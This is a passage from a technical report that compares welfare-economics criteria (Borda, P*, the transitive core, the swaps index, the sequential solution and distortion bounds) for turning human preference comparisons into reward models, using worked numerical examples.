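| x | 3 | shortest | y | 1 |
| y | 2 | second shortest | z, w | 2 |
| z | 1 | second longest | x, w | 2 |
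| w | 1 | longest | x | 1 |

The annotator picks $x$ over $y$ because $x$ is shorter and has only one more error, and picks $y$ over $z$ for the same reason. But $x$ has two more errors than $z$, so the annotator picks $z$ over $x$.

If the developer compares every pair equally often, answers with the same number of wins get the same reward. Let $s$ be the gap between the rewards of $y$ and $z$ and those of $x$ and $w$. The predicted wins for $y$ must add up to the observed 2, so

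$$\sigma(0) + 2\sigma(s) = 2$$

This gives $\sigma(s) = 0.75$ and $s = \ln 3$, about 1.10. The reward model therefore puts $y$ well above $x$.

When the same annotator gets a larger menu, with three or four answers to read, they simplify by choosing the shortest. They never choose $y$ from a menu that contains $x$, so $P^*$ ranks $x$ above $y$, the reverse of the reward order. $P^*$ also ranks $y$ above both $z$ and $w$, and $z$ above $w$. Therefore $x$ is the only one of the four that can't be improved on, yet the reward model puts it in joint last place. With the $\beta$ of 4 used earlier, training on these rewards would multiply the odds of $y$ over $x$ by 81.

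The annotator might instead simplify by taking the answer with the fewest errors, and the shorter one if there is a tie. $P^*$ would still rank $x$ above $y$, because the annotator picks $x$ when only those two are available, and on any larger menu that contains both, $y$ is neither the shortest answer nor the one with the fewest errors. One could discard the choices from larger menus on the grounds that these shortcuts are poor evidence of what is good for anybody, but $P^*$ would then be based only on the circular pairs and would give no usable ranking.

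### The transitive core

People sometimes choose in circles, picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. *The transitive core* (Nishimura, 2018) cites experiments that found such choices between gambles and between payments at different dates. Nishimura assumes that the person has a consistent true preference but makes mistakes when choosing, and looks for the part of that preference that an economist can recover.

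The *transitive core* keeps a preference for $x$ over $y$ only if no third option conflicts with it. Write $x \succsim y$ if the data show $x$ to be at least as good as $y$. The core ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ if, for every option $z$,

$$z \succsim x \;\Rightarrow\; z \succsim y \qquad\text{and}\qquad y \succsim z \;\Rightarrow\; x \succsim z$$

The core ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$ only if every option at least as good as $x$ is also at least as good as $y$, and $x$ is at least as good as every option that $y$ is at least as good as. With the four answers above, the core drops the preference for $x$ over $y$ because $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $x$. It keeps only the preference for $z$ over $w$, which both lose to $y$ and beat $x$.

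Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only criterion that satisfies six axioms. One of these, *prudence*, allows a criterion to rank $x$ above $y$ only if the choices reveal that preference. Another requires it to keep any revealed preference that isn't part of a cycle. A third, *downward consistency*, requires any ranking made with all the options present to still hold when some are removed. So adding an option can remove a ranking or break a tie, but can't reverse a strict ranking. Borda scores can reverse one, as when adding C to the pool moved B from below A to above it.

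When each pair always has the same winner, the reward order agrees with the core on every pair the core ranks. Suppose the core ranks $x$ above $y$. Setting $z = x$ in the left-hand condition shows that $x$ beats $y$. The right-hand condition implies that $x$ also beats everything $y$ beats. So $x$ has at least one more win than $y$, and it gets a higher reward when the data are balanced. If some option wins every comparison, the fit reaches a minimum only with the small penalty on large scores, but the order is the same. Nishimura notes a similar result for a ranking by how many options each one beats or ties with.

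If judgments about a pair vary, one must first turn the win rates into statements that one option is at least as good as another. Nishimura uses different conversions in different settings, and in the presentation example two of them give different rankings.

If any mixture of choices between two options counts as indifference, B is better than C, and A is as good as either. The core then ranks B first, A second and C last, as the reward model does. A ranks below B because C is as good as A but not as good as B, and above C because A is as good as B and C is not.

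This inference is reasonable if people fail to notice small differences. Nishimura shows that when someone notices only differences in value above some threshold, the core recovers the true order, provided that the options cover a wide enough range of values. If A is hard to tell apart from both B and C, but B is clearly better than C, then A probably lies between them. In the presentation example, though, the near-even splits may come from two groups with firm and opposite views, in which case A can be much better than B for one group and much worse for the other.

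Alternatively, the majority can decide each pair. A then beats both B and C, and B beats C. These results contain no cycle to remove, so the core ranks the options A, B, C, which contradicts the reward order. A core built from majorities always ranks a Condorcet winner first.

Another of Nishimura's examples, scaled down here to three options and 100 judges, illustrates how fragile that result is. It differs from the presentation example only in that one judge changes from A, B, C to C, A, B. A still beats B by 51 to 49, but A and C now tie, so the core leaves A and B unranked. Nishimura regards this as an advantage, because all but one of the judges put B first or second, while A divides them. The average number of wins per judge hardly changes, going from 1.49 to 1.48 for B, from 1.02 to 1.01 for A, and from 0.49 to 0.51 for C.

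Missing comparisons are a bigger obstacle in practice, because preference datasets leave nearly all pairs uncompared. Nishimura reports that no criterion satisfies all six axioms if the data can leave some pairs uncompared, and leaves open what to use instead.

### The swaps index

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, choose the complete ranking that fits the choices best. For a given ranking, take each choice and count the options on the menu that the ranking places above the chosen one. These are the options that one would have to swap with the chosen one to make the choice fit the ranking. If $f(S,a)$ is the frequency with which the person faces menu $S$ and chooses $a$, the total cost of the ranking is

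$$\sum_{(S,a)} f(S,a)\,\big|\{x \in S : x \text{ ranks above } a\}\big|$$

For any ranking, one can count the available options it places above the one the person chose, and average that count over all observed choices. The *swaps index* is the lowest average any ranking gives, and Apesteguia and Ballester treat the ranking that gives it as the person's welfare ranking.

When menus have two options, each judgment that contradicts a ranking adds 1 to that ranking's total. The method picks the ranking with the lowest total, so it picks the one that contradicts the fewest judgments. If every pair has the same number of judgments, this is the same as *Kemeny's rule*, a voting rule that picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters. A choice from a larger menu counts as several pairwise judgments. For example, choosing one of five options has the same effect on the total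 as four pairwise wins for that option.

In the presentation example, the costs are as follows, adding up the share of contradicted judgments for each pair.

| Ranking | A and B | A and C | B and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.98 |
| B, A, C | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B, C, A | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 1.02 |

The three rankings with C above B have totals of 1.98 or more. The welfare ranking is therefore A, B, C, and the reward order comes second, contradicting two more of the 300 judgments. Apesteguia and Ballester make the frequencies of all choices add up to 1, which divides these totals by three and gives an index of about 0.33. They recommend more caution when the index is high, and here even the best ranking contradicts a third of the judgments.

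Both leading rankings place B above C, so B's unanimous win over C adds no swaps to either and doesn't help B against A. The Borda count gives B a full point for the same win. The comparison pool also matters less for the swaps ranking. Comparing B with C more often can't change the result, because the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair. If the majorities formed a cycle, any ranking would contradict at least one of them, and the number of judgments on each pair could then determine which.

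Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method can recover a person's true ranking from noisy choices. The main condition is that, for any two options, the person chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all menus that contain both. The error rate can vary from menu to menu. Suppose the presenter's true ranking is A, B, C, and they choose wrongly 49% of the time between the blunt reply and a warm one but always notice padding. These error rates would produce exactly the win rates in the example. The swaps ranking would be correct, and the reward model would wrongly rank B above A.

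If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, both methods recover the true order. The Borda ranking also relies on the size of each majority, while the swaps ranking requires only that each majority prefer the better option. Even this is a strong assumption when the majority is 51 to 49.

The swaps ranking can also contradict $P^*$. In one of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, with the error frequency set to 1%, a person makes 100 choices. They pick $x$ over $y$ 49 times, $y$ over $z$ 49 times, $z$ over $x$ once, and $y$ from all three once. The swaps ranking is $x, y, z$, which only two choices contradict. A reward model fitted to the 99 pairwise choices gives the same order. But $P^*$ ranks $z$ above $x$, because the person never chose $x$ when $z$ was available. They had only two opportunities to do so, but $P^*$ does not depend on the number of opportunities.

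In the example with four answers, the swaps ranking depends on which menus the data include. With only the six pairwise choices, it is $y, z, w, x$, which contradicts only the choice of $x$ over $y$. Like the reward model, this ranking conflicts with $P^*$. Adding the choices from the five larger menus, where the annotator picks the shortest answer, and counting every menu once changes the best ranking to $x, y, z, w$. That ranking requires 2 swaps, compared with 10 for $y, z, w, x$. The reward model's conflict with $P^*$ is therefore due in large part to the data, and replacing the Borda rule with Kemeny's alone would not remove it.

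### The sequential solution

The *sequential solution* in Horan and Sprumont's *Welfare criteria from choice* (2015) relies even more heavily on large menus. The best option is the one the person chooses when every option is available. The second-best is the one they choose from the rest, and so on down to the last option.

Horan and Sprumont prove that this is the only complete ranking that agrees with $P^*$ wherever $P^*$ ranks a pair, treats all options alike and satisfies an axiom called *persistence*. Suppose two people's choices lead to the same welfare ranking, and a third person's choice from every menu matches the choice of at least one of them. Persistence requires the third person to get the same ranking. Horan and Sprumont find the axiom natural but don't claim that it is morally compelling. They defend it partly on practical grounds, because there are enormous numbers of possible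 rules and persistence narrows them down.

The sequential solution ranks the four answers $x, y, z, w$ for an annotator who takes the shortest answer from any large menu, and $z, w, x, y$ for one who takes the answer with the fewest errors from those menus. Both annotators make the same pairwise choices, so comparison data can't distinguish between them. With $n$ options, the sequential solution uses choices from $n-1$ menus, and only the last has two options. A full set of comparisons includes the choice from that last menu but doesn't show which pair the menu contains.

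Nobody in the presentation example chose from all three replies. If each of the 100 judges picked their own favourite, 51 would choose A and 49 would choose B. The majority's choice puts A first, and B then beats C, so the ranking is A, B, C. But a single person who weighs a motive for brevity against a motive for comfort by the Borda rule, as described earlier, would pick B from all three and then A over C, which gives the ranking B, A, C. The sequential solution could match the reward order or differ from it, and asking the presenter one more question would settle which.

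Choices from larger menus also help rank options that form a cycle. Suppose $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Renaming $a$ as $b$, $b$ as $c$ and $c$ as $a$ leaves the pairwise data unchanged. A rule that treats all options alike must then produce a ranking that renaming also leaves unchanged, and no strict ranking meets this condition. Horan and Sprumont give an example of a rule that uses only pairs and breaks such cycles by a fixed order of names, which arbitrarily favours one option. A reward model avoids this by giving all three the same score. The sequential solution can rank them because it uses the choice from the full menu.

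### How much the cautious criteria leave unranked

$P^*$ and the transitive core might leave too many pairs unranked to be of much use. Bouacida and Martin attribute this objection to four economists who argue for a different approach. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a cognitive process distorts one underlying preference differently in different circumstances. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for basing welfare judgments on a model of how people choose. With a suitable model, an economist can infer more from the same choices. The Bradley–Terry model can serve this purpose if one believes that conflict is random error around a single set of values.

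Bouacida and Martin measured how incomplete the two cautious criteria are in practice. In a laboratory experiment, 102 students chose between plans for receiving 48 euros in instalments over nine months. There were two sets of four plans, and each student made 22 choices, one from every possible menu within each set. The field data covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 people living alone. About half of the students and all of the shoppers made inconsistent choices. The figures below are averages for the people who chose inconsistently.

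| Measure | Laboratory | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked by $P^*$ | 80% | 99.2% |
| Pairs ranked by the transitive core | 76% | 98.5% |
| Options left per menu under $P^*$ | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Options left per menu under the transitive core | 1.38 | 1.60 |

The last two rows give the average number of options on a menu that the criterion doesn't rank below another. In most cases, the criteria come close to picking a single option, but $P^*$ ranked half the pairs or fewer for 9% of the inconsistent students. The grocery data lacked choices from many possible menus, and $P^*$ formed cycles for 19% of the shoppers. The transitive core formed none, so it may be safer when data are missing.

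These results are less encouraging for reward modelling than they look, because each pair of payment plans appeared together on only four menus, which gave the students few chances to contradict themselves. In the small study of repeated judgments described earlier, people gave the same answer only 68% of the time. $P^*$ could therefore leave up to a third of such pairs unranked after two judgments by one person.

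$P^*$ ranks even fewer pairs when several people's judgments are pooled, because it then requires everyone to agree. The four annotators in MultiPref split on 39% of the pairs that the researchers counted. Larger panels would split more often because each added judgment is another chance for disagreement, just as one person's mistakes leave $P^*$ with fewer ranked pairs as their judgments accumulate.

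Bernheim and Rangel also prove that $P^*$ comes close to the standard economic ranking when departures from consistent choice are small. They measure the size of a departure by how far the chosen option is from the best one, not by how often the person errs. $P^*$ therefore stays close to the standard ranking for someone who always picks something almost as good as the best, but an annotator who clicks on the wrong answer once in a thousand judgments can still remove a ranking that the other 999 support.

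### Whether to fill the gaps

Bernheim and Rangel accept that $P^*$ can be very coarse when choices conflict badly. To remedy this, they prefer to discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options, which can only add to the pairs that $P^*$ ranks. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Nobody would treat this as evidence of what the visitors want. Similarly, a developer could discard a judgment if a later check showed that the annotator had missed a factual error. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bernheim later made this a separate step, in which the economist decides which choices deserve deference before building a criterion from them.

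Discarding mistakes doesn't help with A and B, because neither group of judgments rests on a misunderstanding. The developer could ask the presenter which mood should count. Bernheim and Rangel doubt that such questions settle anything, because the answer is another choice made under a particular condition. If the presenter answers while calm, the developer still needs a reason to trust the calm mood over the anxious one.

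When someone usually chooses $x$ over $y$, a more obvious remedy is to rank $x$ above $y$ and ignore the exceptions. Bernheim and Rangel raise two objections, both of which also apply to reward models and the swaps index. First, different ways of counting choices can give different answers. Annotators might judge replies mostly when they are calm, while users ask for help mostly when they are nervous, so the most common choice in the data could be uncommon in use. Second, people may judge best in the rare condition, for example if they usually misread the options unless someone presents them in a particular way.

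Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) show that economists can still evaluate policies when each person's preferences are incomplete in the way Bernheim and Rangel describe. In the presentation example, $P^*$ rules out C and leaves both A and B as acceptable replies. A developer who followed it would have a reason to train the model not to pad its answers, but no reason to push it from A towards B. For a 51 to 49 split, this seems more sensible than the reward model's gap of 0.71. But $P^*$ would also leave A and B unranked if the split were 98 to 2, which looks hard to defend.

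The main criteria compare as follows on the presentation example.

| Criterion | Data needed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reward order (Borda) | Win rates against a common pool | B, A, C |
| $P^*$ | Choices from all menus to guarantee no cycles | B above C, A unranked |
| Transitive core, mixed choices as indifference | A result for every pair | B, A, C |
| Transitive core, from majorities | The majority's choice on every pair | A, B, C |
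| Swaps index | How often people chose each option from each menu, where pairs are enough | A, B, C |
| Sequential solution | Choices from the full menu and then from what remains | Unknown from pairs, A, B, C if the majority picks A from all three |

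## When the Borda ranking tracks utility, and when it does not

The criteria compared so far agree that B is better than C but disagree about A. Many designers would settle this by asking which reply does the most good on average. In hidden-context notation, each option $a$ has a utility $u(a,z)$ that depends on the context $z$, such as who is judging or their mood, and the standard is the average over contexts, $\bar u(a) = \mathbb{E}_z[u(a,z)]$. If the contexts are different people, this assumes that a utility of 0.9 means the same for everyone. Even if that holds, the reward order matches the order by average utility only under fairly narrow conditions.

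### Noise that is the same for every option

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model's Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility when two conditions hold. First, the deviations of each option's utility in hidden context $z$ from its average, $\varepsilon(a) = u(a,z) - \bar u(a)$, must be independent and identically distributed across options. Second, whenever one option has higher average utility than another, its win rate against the other must exceed one half. Normally and uniformly distributed deviations both satisfy the second condition.

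The proof compares win rates one opponent at a time. Suppose $\bar u(x) > \bar u(y)$. Against any third option $b$, $x$ wins at least as often as $y$ does, because the noise in their utilities has the same distribution and $x$ has the higher average. When $x$ and $y$ are compared directly, $x$ wins more than half the time. So $x$ has a higher Borda score, and therefore a higher reward.

This extends the earlier result for Bradley–Terry noise, since the developer doesn't need to know the shape of the noise. But noise of this kind could not produce the presentation table. In the table, A beats B more than half the time, so A would have to have the higher average. B always beats C, so A would always have to beat C too, but it does so only 51% of the time.

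The condition that all options have equally large noise can also fail. Suppose annotators judge short answers perfectly but misjudge one long answer by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 2. The long answer is worth 2.2, one short answer is worth 2, and all other answers are short and worth 0. The good short answer always beats the answers worth 0, while the long one beats them 86% of the time. If most of the pool is worth 0, the reward model ranks the long answer second, even though it is better and wins 54% of direct comparisons with the good short answer. The experiment with the hidden coin flip failed for a similar reason, because the coin affected only options at 0.8 or above.

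### Two populations with the same win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two options and a fair coin. The first option is always worth 0. The coin decides the value of the second, which is 3 or −1 in one case and 1 or −3 in the other. The second option wins half its comparisons in both cases, but its average utility is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. A deterministic algorithm given only the comparisons must rank the options the same way in both cases, so its ranking is wrong in at least one of them.

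That proof relies on an exact tie, but the problem can also arise without one. Here are two sets of utilities that could produce the presentation table if each judge always picks the reply with the higher utility.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First population, 51 judges | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First population, 49 judges | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.51** | **0.95** | **0.25** |
| Second population, 51 judges | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
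| Second population, 49 judges | 0.95 | 1 | 0.97 |
| **Average** | **0.98** | **0.54** | **0.48** |

In both populations, 51 judges rank the replies A, B, C and 49 rank them B, C, A, so the two populations have the same win rates. In the first, the 51 like B almost as much as A, and B is much better overall. In the second, the 49 are happy with any of the three replies, and A is much better overall. The reward model ranks B first in both, which is right for the first population but gives only 55% of the highest possible average utility in the second. A rule that always followed the majority would choose A in both, which is right for the second population but gives 54% of the highest possible average utility in the first.

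B has the higher average utility whenever the 49 prefer B to A at least about 4% more strongly than the 51 prefer A to B, since $51/49 \approx 1.04$. The data contain no direct evidence of the relative strength of these preferences. Maskin's argument uses the position of C as indirect evidence of it, but in the second population that evidence is misleading.

In the second population, pairwise majorities and average utility both give the order A, B, C. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to show that the reward order can differ from the average-utility order even when most people prefer the option with higher average utility in every comparison. So the failure can occur without a selfish majority outvoting a needy minority.

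### Positions and stakes

The earlier formula for the Borda score, as an option's average position within each context, helps explain which differences in utility get lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that average utility and Borda are both averages of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

For average utility, $g_z$ leaves the utility unchanged. For Borda, $g_z$ converts it into the option's position, expressed as a percentile.

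Borda scores and average utility give the same ranking if the options' utilities are evenly spaced within each context and cover the same range in all of them. In the presentation example, this would mean every judge gives 1 to their first choice, 0.5 to their second and 0 to their last. The average utilities would then be 0.51, 0.745 and 0.245, the same as the Borda scores.

In practice, most answers probably have middling utility, and a few are excellent or terrible. If utilities are roughly normal within a context, the curve relating utility to percentile is S-shaped. Improving an answer from average to one standard deviation above average raises its percentile by 34 points, but improving it from two standard deviations above average to three raises it by only 2. Borda therefore gives too little weight to differences among very good or very bad options, which are often the differences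 that matter most.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical company whose assistant helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the trained assistant mentions the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most students but may leave poorer students unaware of how they could afford college.

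Suppose 20% of the customers have low incomes. Seeing the grant information could lead them to move an answer from the bottom of their ranking to the top, but this would add at most 0.2 to its Borda score. The other 80% would cancel that gain by ranking the answer 25 percentage points lower, even if they hardly cared. The maximum gain is the same whether the grant is worth fifty dollars or enough to make a degree possible.

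Asking people for scores instead of comparisons can recover average utility, but only if the scores measure utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that fitting a model to utility ratings by least squares recovers the average, but the annotator we saw earlier scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. They also warn that deferring to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda limits the effect of any one judgment, which protects against fanatics and exaggeration but sometimes means ignoring real need.

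### How much average utility can be lost

No method can always find the best option. A method's *distortion* measures how bad its choice can be. It is the highest possible ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

If people always choose the option they prefer, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. Half the judges might mildly prefer one option, while the others strongly prefer the alternative. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang make the problem more tractable by assuming that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person with utilities $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ picks $x$ with probability

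$$\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

Their paper writes this parameter as $\beta$, but this report uses $\eta$ to distinguish it from the $\beta$ that controls drift from the base model. They call it a temperature, but unlike a usual temperature, a higher $\eta$ makes choices less random. At $\eta = 4.6$, someone picks the best possible option over the worst possible one 99% of the time, but picks an option that is only 0.1 better 61% of the time.

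Random choices show how strongly people feel, because people make more mistakes when they care less. With $\eta = 4.6$, the two populations above no longer produce the same data. A beats B in 32% of comparisons in the first population, since the 51 often pick B by mistake and the 49 almost never pick A. In the second, A beats B in 72%. Borda then puts the best reply first in both. Choices carry less of this information as $\eta$ rises, and in the second population Borda no longer puts the best reply first once $\eta$ passes about 33. At that value, judges pick the reply they prefer about 84% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.05.

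Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain the effect in the same way: when choices follow utility more reliably, they reveal less about its intensity. More careful annotators can therefore make the worst case worse, even though their choices are less noisy.

The bounds depend on the quantity

$$\kappa(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

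This comes from comparing two slopes of the logistic curve. It is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4. Its average slope between 0 and $\eta$ is a smaller number, $\ell = (\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12)/\eta$. For any utilities between 0 and 1, one can show that

$$\sigma\big(\eta(u(x)-u(y))\big) - \tfrac12 \;\leq\; \eta\left(\tfrac14\,u(x) - \ell\,u(y)\right)$$

If $x$ wins at least half its comparisons with $y$, the left side averages to zero or more over the population. The right side must then do so too, which gives $\bar u(y) \le \kappa(\eta)\,\bar u(x)$, where $\kappa(\eta) = 1/(4\ell)$. The majority winner between two options can therefore have lower average utility than the loser, but by at most a factor of $\kappa(\eta)$.

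Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below $\kappa$ when each person provides one comparison and there are many options. Suppose $\eta = 4.6$ and about 19% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 81% give the special option 0 and everything else 0.1. If the shares are set precisely, comparisons between any two options split evenly. The special option has 2.3 times the average utility of any other, but the data look as if everyone were indifferent. No method can then do better than chance at picking the special option, and with many options it will nearly always pick another.

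Nash learning, which trains a model that no rival model beats on average in comparisons, achieves this best possible guarantee. Borda's guarantee is weaker because a Borda winner may lose to the best option directly and rank above it only because of its results against other options. *Distortion of AI Alignment* gives an upper bound of $\kappa^2$ for Borda. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* gives a bound of $2\kappa$, which is tighter when $\eta$ is above about 3.8. This bound holds even if some options are more common in the pool than others.

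| Guaranteed distortion is at most | $\eta = 1$ | $\eta = 4.6$ | $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, the best possible | 1.08 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| Borda, with no limit on drift | 1.17 | 4.7 | 10.0 |

When $\eta$ is large, Borda's distortion can come close to $\eta$, so the bound in the second row can't be improved much. Labelling by majority vote doesn't help, because the Copeland rule has the same upper bound of $2\kappa$ and similar bad cases. Counting only first choices is worse, since many good options can split the vote and let a poor one win.

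These figures assume unlimited data, a single question and a model free to write any answer. The guarantee for Borda fails when developers limit drift from the base model, and the loss can then grow exponentially with $\eta$. In one example, $\eta = 10$ and there are three options, Q, R and S. Of every 1,000 people, 999 value S at 1, Q at 0.1 and R at 0. The remaining person values R at 1 and the other two at 0. S makes up 99.9% of the comparison pool, Q and R share the rest equally, and the base model writes Q and R but never S.

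Nearly everyone picks S over either alternative, so the rewards of Q and R depend on rare exceptions. R beats S in 0.105% of comparisons, mostly because of the one person who loves it. Q beats S in 0.062%, because even a value of 0.1 rarely leads anyone to pick it over S. R therefore gets a higher reward than Q, although 73% prefer Q when comparing the two directly. With a weak enough penalty, the trained model will write only R, whose average utility is 0.001, even though it could write Q, whose average is 0.1.

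In practice, developers penalize drift, which is equivalent to setting a fixed limit on it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* therefore compares a model trained with this penalty only to models that drift no further. Under this comparison, Nash learning keeps its guarantee of $\kappa$, and the bad cases for ordinary reward learning remain. If developers also choose the two answers in each pair together, instead of drawing them independently, the loss from reward learning has no upper limit even for a fixed $\eta$. Nobody has yet established a good upper bound for the more natural case in which the pool matches what the base model writes.

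I would not put much weight on the largest ratios. In the last example, the trained model achieves a hundredth of the utility it could, but the loss is only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* notes that people in the choice model choose by differences in utility, while distortion measures ratios. Adding a large constant to everyone's utilities would therefore leave every choice unchanged but bring the ratio close to 1.

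Real populations may also be far from the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used human ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with ratings they had held back. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 in its worst-served group. A version that could serve different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08. Both figures are well below the theoretical limits, although neither is for Borda and coffee is an easy case.

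Collecting a little more information from each person could help more than using a cleverer rule. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under suitable conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify which types of people make up the population. A developer could then also pursue goals other than maximizing average utility. For example, an option worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

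### When people choose badly

So far, we have assumed that the utilities that drive people's choices also measure what is good for them. But people make mistakes, and some mistakes bias their choices in the same direction every time.

Suppose, in a variation on the presentation example, that B is better than C by 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. With random errors alone, B wins 62% of their comparisons and gets the higher reward. But if tired annotators skim the replies and take length as a sign of care, adding 1 to C's apparent value, then C wins 62% of the time. The fitted reward then puts C ahead by 0.5, and collecting more judgments makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

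The theorem about noise still holds here. It guarantees the order of the average utilities behind people's choices, and those utilities now include the mistake. The data would be identical if C really were better by 0.5 and nobody had skimmed. Telling these two cases apart requires some account of how the annotators chose.

This is the central argument for model-based welfare economics, the approach of Manzini and Mariotti and of Rubinstein and Salant. In Rubinstein and Salant's version, the economist proposes a process that distorts a person's true ranking and works out which reported rankings each true ranking could produce. The economist then keeps only the true rankings that could have produced every observed report.

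Inferring the true ranking from an assumption about errors sometimes gives the same answer as Borda. In one example from the literature, a voter ranks three parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. If errors can only swap parties that are next to each other in the true ranking, that ranking must be Centre, Left, Right. Borda gives the same order, with 3 points for Centre, 2 for Left and 1 for Right.

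A different process can reverse the result. Suppose someone reports the rankings $c, b, a, d$ and $d, b, a, c$. Both put $b$ above $a$, so the unambiguous choice relation does too. Borda puts $b$ first with 4 points and $a$ last with 2. But Rubinstein and Salant consider a person who, whenever he or she reverses two options, also reverses everything between them. Only two true rankings could then have produced both reports, $c, a, b, d$ and $d, a, b, c$. Both put $a$ above $b$, so on this theory the only preference the person expressed both times is a mistake.

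Someone who prefers model-free criteria could see that example as a warning, because the conclusion depends entirely on a theory of error, and different theories can fit the same data. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person sees options in alphabetical order and ranks them $c, a, b$ on Mondays and $a, c, b$ on Fridays. One explanation is that they take the first option that seems good enough, with a standard that varies from day to day, and pick the best available if none qualifies. On Mondays they pass over $a$ and take $c$, so $c$ must be better than $a$. On Fridays $a$ is also good enough, and they take it because it comes first.

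But if the person reads the list from the bottom up, the same reasoning implies that they passed over $c$ on Friday to reach $a$, so $a$ must be better. Two economists who disagree only about the direction of reading would draw opposite conclusions about welfare. A criterion like $P^*$ leaves $a$ and $c$ unranked, which is less informative but doesn't depend on a guess about the person's thought process. Bernheim and Rangel's approach can still discard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options, without a complete theory of their errors.

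Rubinstein and Salant would answer that their theories are testable. The Monday choices, for instance, rule out a person who reads alphabetically and takes the last option seen when none is good enough. Such a person would have picked $b$ from $a$ and $b$, but the actual choice was $a$. When several theories survive, Rubinstein and Salant keep every ranking that any of them allows, which may again leave some pairs undecided.

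Developers are better placed than most economists here because they can run experiments on annotators. They could add empty padding to one of two replies, see how much its win rate changes, and ask the same people again after pointing out the padding. If people then change their minds, it seems reasonable to discount their original judgments, but if they don't, they may like longer replies. A standard reward model combines both effects in one score, so the developer has to separate them before fitting it.

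### Gaining by misreporting

Annotators can also have an incentive to give false answers, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note is a well-known weakness of the Borda rule.

In the presentation example, honest judgments give B 149 wins, A 102 and C 49. The 51 judges who want A already pick it every time, so they can't add to its wins. But they can reduce B's wins by claiming to prefer C to B. If all 51 do this, B falls to 98 wins and C rises to 100, leaving A first with 102. At least 48 of them would have to take part for A to come first outright.

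The other 49 judges can retaliate. They prefer C to A, and if three of them also pretend to prefer C to B, C reaches 103 wins and takes first place. The reward model would then score C, the padded reply, highest, even though every judge privately considers it worse than B.

Paid annotators who judge a few random pairs probably have little reason to attempt this, and coordinating 48 of them would be hard. Users of a product, or an organised group with a cause, may have more to gain, and they might not need to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that contributors who understand the rule can also influence the result by choosing which comparisons to supply. Supporters of B could submit extra honest comparisons of B with C, and three of these were enough to put B first in the earlier calculation.

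Researchers have begun to look for methods that are harder to manipulate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions Median-of-MLEs, which is designed so that people gain almost nothing by lying when they give noisy pairwise labels. The paper's main example is *random dictatorship*, which picks one person at random and follows their ranking. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because a person's ranking matters only if they are picked, and the rule then follows it exactly.

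Ensuring honesty can greatly reduce average utility, though. Suppose people fall into ten equal groups, each with a different favourite worth 1 to that group and nothing to the others, and everyone values an eleventh option at 0.9. If people choose almost without error, a random dictator nearly always picks one of the favourites, for an average utility of about 0.1. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* uses this kind of example to prove that the distortion of random dictatorship grows with the number of options. Borda would pick the eleventh option, since it beats each favourite in about 90% of comparisons.

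## Training rewards on a different criterion

Several of the criteria discussed so far need no new data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that one can compute a voting rule from win rates alone if and only if its result stays the same whenever two people swap some of their judgments and both still have consistent rankings. The Borda and Copeland rules meet this condition. A developer could therefore train one model to predict win rates and later apply a different rule to its predictions.

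The presentation example shows how much would depend on that choice. A, the blunt reply, beats each of the others in 51% of comparisons, while B, the warm reply, always beats C, its padded copy. The standard fit ranks them B, A, C. The alternatives below change the loss, the kind of output or the data, and some are only theoretical so far.

### Acting only where judgments agree

A single score could not follow the unambiguous choice relation $P^*$, because a score ranks every pair. One could instead use several reward functions and rank one answer above another only if all of them do. Two are enough for the presentation example, one ranking the replies in the order A, B, C and the other in the order B, C, A. The only ranking they share is B above C. This approach is derived from the theory and is not an existing method.

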